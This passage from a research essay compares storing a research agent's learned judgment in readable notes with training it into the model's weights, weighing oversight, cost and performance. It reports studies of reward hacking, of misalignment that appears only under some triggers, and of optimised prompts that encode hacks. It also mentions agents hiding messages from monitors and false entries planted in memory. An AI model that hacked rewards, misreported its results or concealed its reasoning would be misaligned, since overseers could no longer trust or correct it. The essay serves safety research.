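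Developers could also keep training the model's character while it learns from results. In the continual-learning post's scenario, the agent gets a small amount of this training every day before it returns to work. The available evidence suggests that it would need more. After one of Shao and colleagues' self-trained models had become less safe, a short round of safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Jose and Stastny also cite work at OpenAI in which adding documents about good AI behaviour midway through training improved scores on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect often disappeared in realistic settings or after further training.

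The third possibility is to change how the training tasks describe the behaviour. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable in this case, so using it no longer counts as misconduct. In an early version of this, Betley and colleagues found that the wider misalignment didn't appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security class.

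Jose and Stastny tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that only a trick could pass them. Models that learned to hack without the extra prompt became more misaligned. With the prompt, models still hacked but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. (They note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in their models.)

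Jose and Stastny then tested whether a model could learn the harmless view of hacking from text beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model expressed this view in every test of its beliefs, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36.

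The documents did work when they taught something new. Another set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and models trained on them gave more consequentialist answers after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create an association but don't easily override one the model already has. They tested one model and one kind of task, with far less text than the model had originally learned from. Their result is still a reason not to judge an agent's research norms by what it says about them, since the model trained on the documents appeared to hold a belief that didn't determine how later training changed it.

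Inoculation also doesn't preserve the norm that the agent breaks. An agent trained with the message "tuning on the test set is fine here" might stay honest about other things, but its training still rewards tuning on the test set. To preserve that norm, the developer has to make sure training doesn't reward breaking it. Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of the tasks without the flaws, and those models had nothing to exploit and didn't become misaligned. For research, this would mean withholding the test data from the agent and having someone else run the baseline. It is hard to see an equivalent for honest reporting, because the developer would have to reward the agent for admitting doubts that only the agent's own work reveals.

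### A bad norm in a file and in the weights

| | In a lesson library | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Possibly all at once, after one rewarded incident | Gradually, over many training steps |
| How it spreads | Through any agent that loads or copies the file | Through every copy of the model, and perhaps models trained on its output |

An overseer can find and delete a written norm more easily than one stored in an agent's weights. Instructing the agent to be careful with its memory helps less. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently, the agents only partly recovered. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with tempting histories, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Emptying the memory would have restored both agents' original behavior,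 because their weights hadn't changed.

A disadvantage of text memory, according to the continual-learning post, is that if an agent keeps everything it has learned in files, anyone who copies the files gets the lessons without having to steal any weights. The post still generally recommends text memory and expresses more concern about shared memories that people can't read. Mallen's countermeasures include keeping several separate memory banks, clearing them periodically, and using a copy of the AI without the memory to monitor the one that has it. The monitor would keep its original norms but might miss problems that only someone with the agent's context could recognise. He warns that readable memory may reduce performance and that agents could hide messages in ordinary text.

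A bad norm in the weights may also appear only in some situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. An agent might therefore follow research norms throughout the overseer's standard tests but break them on projects that resemble its training tasks.

### Testing research norms directly

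None of these studies trained a research agent on its own results and then measured whether it still followed the five norms, and no such study appears to have been published. The experiments on reward hacking used coding problems, and Shao and colleagues mostly measured refusals and treatment of customers. Researchers could run this experiment with existing methods.

They would give an agent one-hour research tasks, each with an opportunity to break one norm that the software can record:

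| Norm | Opportunity in the task | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | One of three repeated runs contradicts the claim | Whether the write-up mentions it |
| Fair baselines | The baseline comes with a poor learning rate | Whether the agent tunes it |
| Controls | The necessary control takes 15 of the 60 minutes | Whether the agent runs it |
| Keeping test data apart | The agent can open the test file | Whether it opens the file before its final choice |
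| Publishing failures | The write-up has an optional section for failed trials | The share of failed trials it lists |

One version of the agent would train on the gain it reports. Another would train on a score from data it never sees. A third would keep its weights fixed and write lessons from the same runs. The researchers would also need a version trained on tasks with no opportunity to break a norm, because training alone can change behaviour. In Golechha and colleagues' study, one model drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the exploits disabled.

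The researchers would measure how often each version breaks each norm before training and at several checkpoints, on tasks unlike the training tasks. Detecting a rise in violations from 10% to 20% would take about 200 runs per norm at each checkpoint (80% power at the 5% significance level). They would also ask each version to explain the norms, to see whether it can still state a rule it no longer follows.

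To test whether learning to break one norm leads an agent to break others, researchers could train another version on tasks where the only norm it can break is the one against looking at the test data, then measure how well it follows the other four. If research agents behave like Yudelson and Ivanov's models, the agent would look at test data more often but otherwise change little. If they behave like Anthropic's models, it would also start to neglect baselines and leave failures out of its reports.

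## What does it cost to keep judgment in written form?

Overseers can read, test and delete a written lesson far more easily than a preference in an agent's weights. Developers may still prefer to keep learned judgment in the weights because of the legibility cost, which is the research performance or money they give up by keeping that judgment readable. Part of this cost is the tokens an agent uses to reread its lessons. Written lessons may also generalise less well, if a model trained on the same experience would have applied it to situations the lessons don't mention. And they would leave out any skills that the agent picks up but nobody can put into words.

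### The price of rereading 500 lessons

Suppose the agent from the 40-trial example has built a library of 500 lessons averaging 150 tokens each, somewhat shorter than its full filtering card. Reading the whole library takes 500 × 150 = 75,000 tokens.

Prices vary between models and change often, so the table assumes round figures of $5 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. With caching, the provider keeps the model's internal state for text it has processed and charges less when a later prompt starts with the same text.

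| How the agent reads its lessons | Tokens per decision | Cost per decision | Cost of 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library, no caching | 75,000 | $0.375 | $375 |
| Whole library, cached | 75,000 | $0.0375 | $37.50 |
| Ten retrieved lessons, no caching | 1,500 | $0.0075 | $7.50 |

Even the most expensive option costs an eighth of the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent for model usage. But the table's figures are for one model call per decision, and agents usually make many calls between decisions, to open files or run commands. Each call processes the whole context again. If the library stayed in the context for 20 calls per decision, 1,000 decisions would cost $7,500 without caching and $750 with it. A developer can avoid this extra cost by having the agent read the lessons in a separate planning call and pass on only the plan. That also gives the overseer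 one place to look for a lesson's influence.

Caching works only while the start of the prompt stays the same. If the agent edits its third lesson, the provider charges full price to process everything after it again. Adding new lessons at the end avoids this, so the cheaper way to maintain a library also preserves the old versions that an overseer needs. Caches also expire, so an agent that waits two hours for an experiment may pay full price for its next decision.

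The model may not make good use of everything it reads. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Paulsen in which models with 128,000-token windows made effective use of only about 20,000 tokens, which is room for about 133 lessons. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, a developer with 500 lessons has to rely on retrieval, which will sometimes miss a relevant lesson.

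The library is about 56,000 words long, which takes a person nearly four hours to read. Checking each lesson against its runs would take 83 hours at ten minutes a lesson. For a library of this size, the overseer's time would probably cost much more than the tokens.

Libraries also grow. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It estimates that an agent writes about 1,000 tokens of notes per task and would fill a million-token window in 50 days. At the assumed prices, reading a full window would cost $5 per call, or $0.50 with caching. Once the window is full, the agent has to merge or discard notes, which risks context collapse.

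At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, repeating Faraday's training from step 100 would cost about $9,400 in GPU time, not counting any model usage. The same money would pay for about 25,000 uncached readings of the library, or 250,000 cached ones. The two aren't equivalent, because Faraday learned far more from its training than 500 lessons could hold. Still, saving money on tokens is little reason by itself for developers to train a few hundred lessons into the weights.

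### Learning by rewriting the prompt

Developers can let a model learn from rewards without changing its weights by having a program rewrite its instructions, a technique called prompt optimisation. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this in a loop:

1. Run a model, the executor, on many training examples with the current instructions, and score its responses.
2. Show the examples, responses and scores to another model, the optimiser, which proposes better instructions.
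3. Keep the best-scoring instructions and repeat.

GRPO reduces each rollout to one number, but GEPA's optimiser can read what went wrong and write a general rule. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20% while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts, on tasks such as answering questions that require several facts. Those tasks are much shorter than research projects. A 35-fold reduction would lower Faraday's 53,000 rollouts to about 1,500, but nobody has shown that Faraday would see the same reduction.

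Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether the optimised instructions reveal what the model learned. They compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** Half of the questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
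- **Conversations about dubious beliefs.** The reward favoured agreeing with the user, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI advice.
- **Word chains, such as "rock", "roll", "dice".** The model had to criticise its own chain, and a grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

The word-chain task resembles research reporting, where an agent that admits doubts about its result may score worse than one that hides them.

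When GEPA's instructions led to frequent hacking, they described the hack in a large majority of cases. On all three tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their chains of thought, even when they hacked about as often. In the conversation task, one optimised prompt told the model to check how the user had treated earlier advice. The model was to debunk the belief if the user consulted professionals, and to call it "objectively true" if the user followed advice without review. The models trained with reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust in their reasoning.

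Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking, a more precise edit than developers can make to weights. The score on the flawed reward generally fell, and the score on what they actually wanted rose. A person could make these deletions instead, since each training run produces only one prompt.

On two of the three tasks, none of the readable, optimised prompts earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning earned part of its reward by hacking, so a lower score isn't entirely a loss. But Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words. They partly closed the gap by training a "teacher" model with reinforcement learning and showing its attempts to GEPA's optimiser, which helped even when they left out the teacher's reasoning.

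An overseer could use the teacher method on a research model that has already learned from its own experiments. The optimiser would read the model's rollouts and write instructions that make an untrained copy behave similarly. If the copy performed nearly as well as the trained model, the instructions would have captured most of what the trained model had learned. A large gap would mean that much of the learned skill was still hidden in the weights.

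The instructions can still be incomplete or misleading:

- **They may leave out what the model already does.** In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor skipped its self-criticism before any optimisation, so GEPA had no reason to recommend this. In the same way, instructions optimised on the 40 trials might never mention filtering, because the model already favours it.
- **Harmless-looking wording can cause hacking.** After the cleanup, one prompt still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. A research prompt might keep an instruction to "lead with the strongest result" and still encourage the agent to leave out failures.

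*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives another example of a strategy that is visible in the prompt. The agents could get information through a query channel. For two Qwen models, GEPA's prompts contained rules for using visible features of the task to predict what the agents needed to know, so the agents could succeed without relying on the channel. A developer who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the channel was working as intended.

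The evidence from research agents is less favourable to text. In Falck and colleagues' study, prompt rewriting barely narrowed GPT-5.5's gap to Faraday, although the two agents ran different models. When researchers tested prompt-based methods and reinforcement learning on the same sequences of changing tasks, the prompt-based methods, such as GEPA and ACE, fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards, so it might lose some of that advantage when training research agents, whose scores are often noisy.

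### Combinations that no lesson covers

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent's written memory works like a memo. The agent benefits from a lesson in a file only after looking it up, as a person does with a diary, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson always has it available. They don't think developers were wrong to build agents this way, since outside stores are easier to audit and reverse, but they object to treating a model as more competent because its store is better stocked.

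Their mathematical argument concerns combinations. Suppose a research agent can make *k* different changes to a training run, and each lesson records how two of them work together, such as a stricter filter and a lower learning rate. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. The agent has lessons about *n* of them, and answers questions about those pairs correctly. For the others, it has to reason from the lessons it has, and it gets at most a share ᾱ of them right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

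n/N + (1 − n/N) ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the agent therefore needs at least this many lessons:

n ≥ N (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

The table applies the formula to a target of 90%.

| Possible changes | Pairs | Accuracy on new pairs (ᾱ) | Lessons needed | Tokens, at 150 per lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 60% | 585 | 87,750 |
| 40 | 780 | 85% | 260 | 39,000 |
| 40 | 780 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
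| 80 | 3,160 | 60% | 2,370 | 355,500 |

If each written lesson covers a pair of changes, doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of lessons. A model that learns in its weights could instead learn the rule that determines how changes combine. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of examples this takes depends on how complex the rule is, not on the number of pairs, if the learning method suits the rule. They don't show that training a language model on its own rollouts meets this condition.

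The argument depends on ᾱ, because the minimum falls to zero if the model can reason well enough from its notes to reach the target on new pairs. Xu and colleagues concede that longer context windows, better retrieval and better prompting can raise ᾱ, and that a rule written in plain language can generalise perfectly while it is in the context. The gap should therefore be widest for an agent that stores individual results, and could disappear for one that writes good general lessons. Such lessons are also the most likely to be overstated, like the "sweet spot" of 2,000 genes in CaliMem.

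Xu and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing the two routes with equal computing resources. One study they cite found that agents did better when they stored their reflections in the weights, especially on new types of question. Others found retrieval better for adding facts, or found that the two routes generalised about equally well.

The researchers propose a test in which an agent works with concepts one at a time over many sessions, then answers questions that combine them. They would compare retrieval, written rules, weight training and a mixture, and score each agent with and without its notes. If agents with fixed weights consistently matched the trained ones on the same budget, the claim about performance would be false for that subject. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* also finds existing tests inadequate because they don't show whether a system can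 combine new facts with old knowledge or revise outdated beliefs.

If the weights stay fixed, the agent loses what it learned whenever its notes are missing, however well the model reasons. Xu and colleagues present this as a limitation, but for an overseer it is an advantage, because removing a note removes the ability that depended on it.

### Concepts and skills that notes may not carry

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues more broadly that longer contexts and better scratchpads help language models keep track of information but don't solve the harder problem of building new knowledge. He says no set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

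Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which a model trained on text containing no linear algebra is given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. It processes its context through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build up all these concepts in order. Writing notes doesn't help, in his view, because the model has to interpret them with the same unchanged weights, whereas a human student can use her notes because her brain changed as she studied.

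A commenter replied that writing gets around the limit on layers. The model can finish one stage of reasoning, write down the result in a form its early layers can use straight away, and build on it for the next token. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations for itself. Byrnes answered that this would only produce another textbook. Neither side has run the experiment, and both agree that current models would fail it.

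The commenter also argued that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because machine learning and statistics already have well-developed concepts. For example, the filtering card uses only ideas the model learned from human text, such as accuracy and uncleaned data, and applies them to one kind of project. Even if Byrnes is right, written lessons could hold most judgments of that sort. They would fail when an agent's experiments led it to a new concept, which is when an overseer would most need an explanation.

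The commenter's solution could also reduce legibility, because people might find it hard to follow notes that a model learned to write for its own early layers. The same risk applies to a training loop that *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches but hasn't tested. In that loop, a model does one task, writes notes, uses them on another task and earns a reward for both results, but the reward doesn't favour notes that people can read.

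Some skills are hard to put into words even when the concepts are familiar. An experienced researcher may sense from a loss curve that a run will fail but be unable to explain why. Faraday's training may have taught it to recognise problems in this way, but the experiments don't show whether an agent could have written the skill down.

A developer can store examples instead of explanations. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts this way, from positions and moves. For a research agent, each example could be a pair of plans with the better one marked. If a pair took 1,000 tokens, 500 pairs would take 500,000 tokens, which would cost $2.50 per uncached reading at the assumed price. An overseer could read every example but would still have to work out what they had in common.

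### Pressure to move judgment into the weights

If agents that learn in their weights do better research, a laboratory that keeps its agents' judgment in text may fall behind its competitors. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers consider the lack of continual learning a big roadblock. Companies are also trying to sell continual learning. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* interviews the founders of Engram, a start-up that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would. The interview provides little evidence on whether this works better than notes, but it shows that investors see a market for it.

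A developer can measure a gain on a benchmark within days, but the harm from judgment that nobody can read may appear only after months, when an overseer tries to find out why an agent pursued a bad direction. The developer may never trace that harm back to its choice of memory.

Several practical advantages work in the other direction, even for developers with no interest in oversight:

- **Debugging.** An engineer can open the file, find the bad lesson and delete it.
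- **Moving to a new model.** A new model can read the old model's lessons immediately. An adapter trained for the old weights generally won't fit the new ones, so the developer would have to train it again with every release.
- **Serving many users.** Providers save money by running many requests through the same weights at once. Separate weights for each user or project make this harder.

These advantages grow as developers build tools around text, such as interfaces for reviewing lessons and systems that let agents share them. A developer who later wanted to store judgment in the weights would have to replace those tools, so the new method would need to be much better to justify the switch. This path dependence favours whichever approach is established first. After years of training experience into the weights, a developer would find it equally hard to return to text, because nobody would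 have written the lessons down.

Path dependence can keep memory in readable form if weight training performs slightly better, but probably not if it performs much better. The size of this gap in research is still unknown. Qin and colleagues measured how much agents gain from keeping their files between problems, but didn't compare this with the gain from weight training.

### A precedent in readable reasoning

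Developers face a similar trade-off with chains of thought. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a "monitorability tax", the performance a developer may have to give up by not training hard on the chain of thought itself. OpenAI avoided such training with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduced the pressure on the model to hide its cheating.

The readability of models' reasoning and agents' notes began as a by-product. Models reason in text because it improves their answers, and agents keep notes in text because developers could add files to a model without retraining it. Developers therefore got the safety benefit without giving anything up, and may reconsider using text when a better but unreadable method appears.

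An overseer can review a lesson library before the agent starts its next project. Biddulph and Carroll point out that a chain of thought covers only the task at hand, so the overseer can't read all of a model's strategies in advance. It may also omit choices that the model makes without reasoning in text. But developers might have to give up more to keep a lesson library than to keep chains of thought. With chains of thought, they avoid one kind of training pressure and can still train on the results. A strict rule that all research judgment stay in text would prevent them from training a research agent on its own results.

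### Mixed designs

Developers can combine the two stores and keep only part of the judgment in text. The table lists the main options. Researchers don't appear to have tested how well any of them keeps an agent's research judgment readable.

| Design | What an overseer can still inspect | What stays hidden | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt, fixed weights | Everything the training added | Leanings the model already had | Three tasks with flawed rewards |
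| Optimised prompt that imitates a trained model | Strategies that transfer to the prompt | Skills that don't | The same three tasks |
| Text and weights learn together | The part stored in the context | What training adds to the weights | Reasoning tasks |
| Safety rules in text, skills in weights | The rules | Whether the weights still follow them | Persuasion games, where the effect faded |
| Separate adapters that developers can switch off | Which experience went into which adapter | What each adapter learned | Adapters are common, but this use is mostly a proposal |
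| Weight training only after review | The lessons that people approved | Side effects of the training | Pipelines exist, but not at large scale |
| Retained rollouts | The evidence used in training | How each run changed the weights | Small attribution experiments |

The best-tested combination is Fast-Slow Training, from *Learning, Fast and Slow*. It treats a model's context as "fast" weights that absorb the details of a task from written feedback, while reinforcement learning changes the actual weights more slowly. Across reasoning tasks, it needed up to three times less data than reinforcement learning alone and consistently reached higher performance. The models also drifted up to 70% less from the original and learned the next task more easily. In these experiments, keeping part of the learning in the context improved performance.

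Keeping task-specific judgment in the context, with little change to the weights, would help an overseer because earlier safety tests would remain more relevant. But a small drift doesn't prove good behaviour, since one of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to hack despite a stronger penalty for drifting.

Keeping only the safety-critical rules in text would leave few rules to write down, but reinforcement learning may teach the agent to break them. For example, an agent's file might say "choose the method before opening the test data" while reinforcement learning improves its skill at designing experiments. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) put definitions of the permitted and forbidden persuasion strategies in the prompt, then trained the model on outcomes. Before training, the guidance reduced forbidden strategies per game by 6.2% for a 4-billion-parameter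 model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. As training continued, the models quickly returned to the forbidden strategies, even though their reasoning showed awareness of which ones the prompt prohibited.

Biddulph and Carroll's cleaned prompts worked better, probably because the weights stayed fixed while the text changed. If the weights are also being trained, the reward has to agree with the written rules, or training can teach the model to ignore them. Even with fixed weights, the instructions can come to exploit the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking through training weights, selecting among outputs and editing prompts, without assuming that guarantees known for selection also hold for edited prompts.

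Xu and colleagues recommend a design in which retrieval handles daily work and a separate, slower process trains selected experience into the weights. They argue that text and weights need different controls because they fail in different ways. Text is easier to contaminate. If one web page in 1,000 planted a lasting false entry in an agent's memory, an agent that read 1,000 pages would have a 63% chance of storing at least one, assuming that nobody checked or deleted entries. People can limit the damage by inspecting, filtering and deleting entries. A false entry has to pass through training to reach the weights, but there it may do wider damage and be harder to remove.

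Xu and colleagues therefore ask that weight updates come with records of where each training example came from, saved checkpoints, and tests that block an update if performance or safety declines. They would put updates into limited-scope adapters that a developer can disable or replace. They acknowledge that nobody has made these controls reliable at large scale.

The filtering card shows how the process could work for research judgment. The agent writes the card with its evidence. A person opens the runs, confirms the counts and checks the card's limit to uncleaned web text. The developer then trains an adapter on the approved cards about data selection and compares the agent's plans with and without it, for both web text and encyclopedia text. If the adapter makes the agent favour filtering on both, the limit to uncleaned web text was lost in training, and the developer rejects the update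 or keeps the card in text. The agent never learns directly from the 40 raw rollouts, so an accident in one of them, such as a lower learning rate, is less likely to influence the weights.

Review before training tells an overseer what a developer meant the model to learn, but not everything it learned. If the agent generated the training text from the cards, that text could also pass on some of the agent's other habits, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Switching off the adapter would remove those habits along with the lesson.

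A comment under *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests removing the hacking instructions from a prompt, then saving compute by either caching the long prompt or training it into the weights. Because cached lessons cost little, a developer would have more reason to train a library into the weights if it held several thousand lessons than if it held 500.

Keeping the rollouts is the cheapest safeguard, and developers can add it to any of these designs. If Faraday's 53,000 rollouts averaged 100,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, their text would take up about 21 gigabytes. That is less than half the size of one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The experiments' data and code could need much more space, but with the text alone, a later overseer could search for the runs that led to a preference,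 or have a better model write the lessons that the developer never collected.
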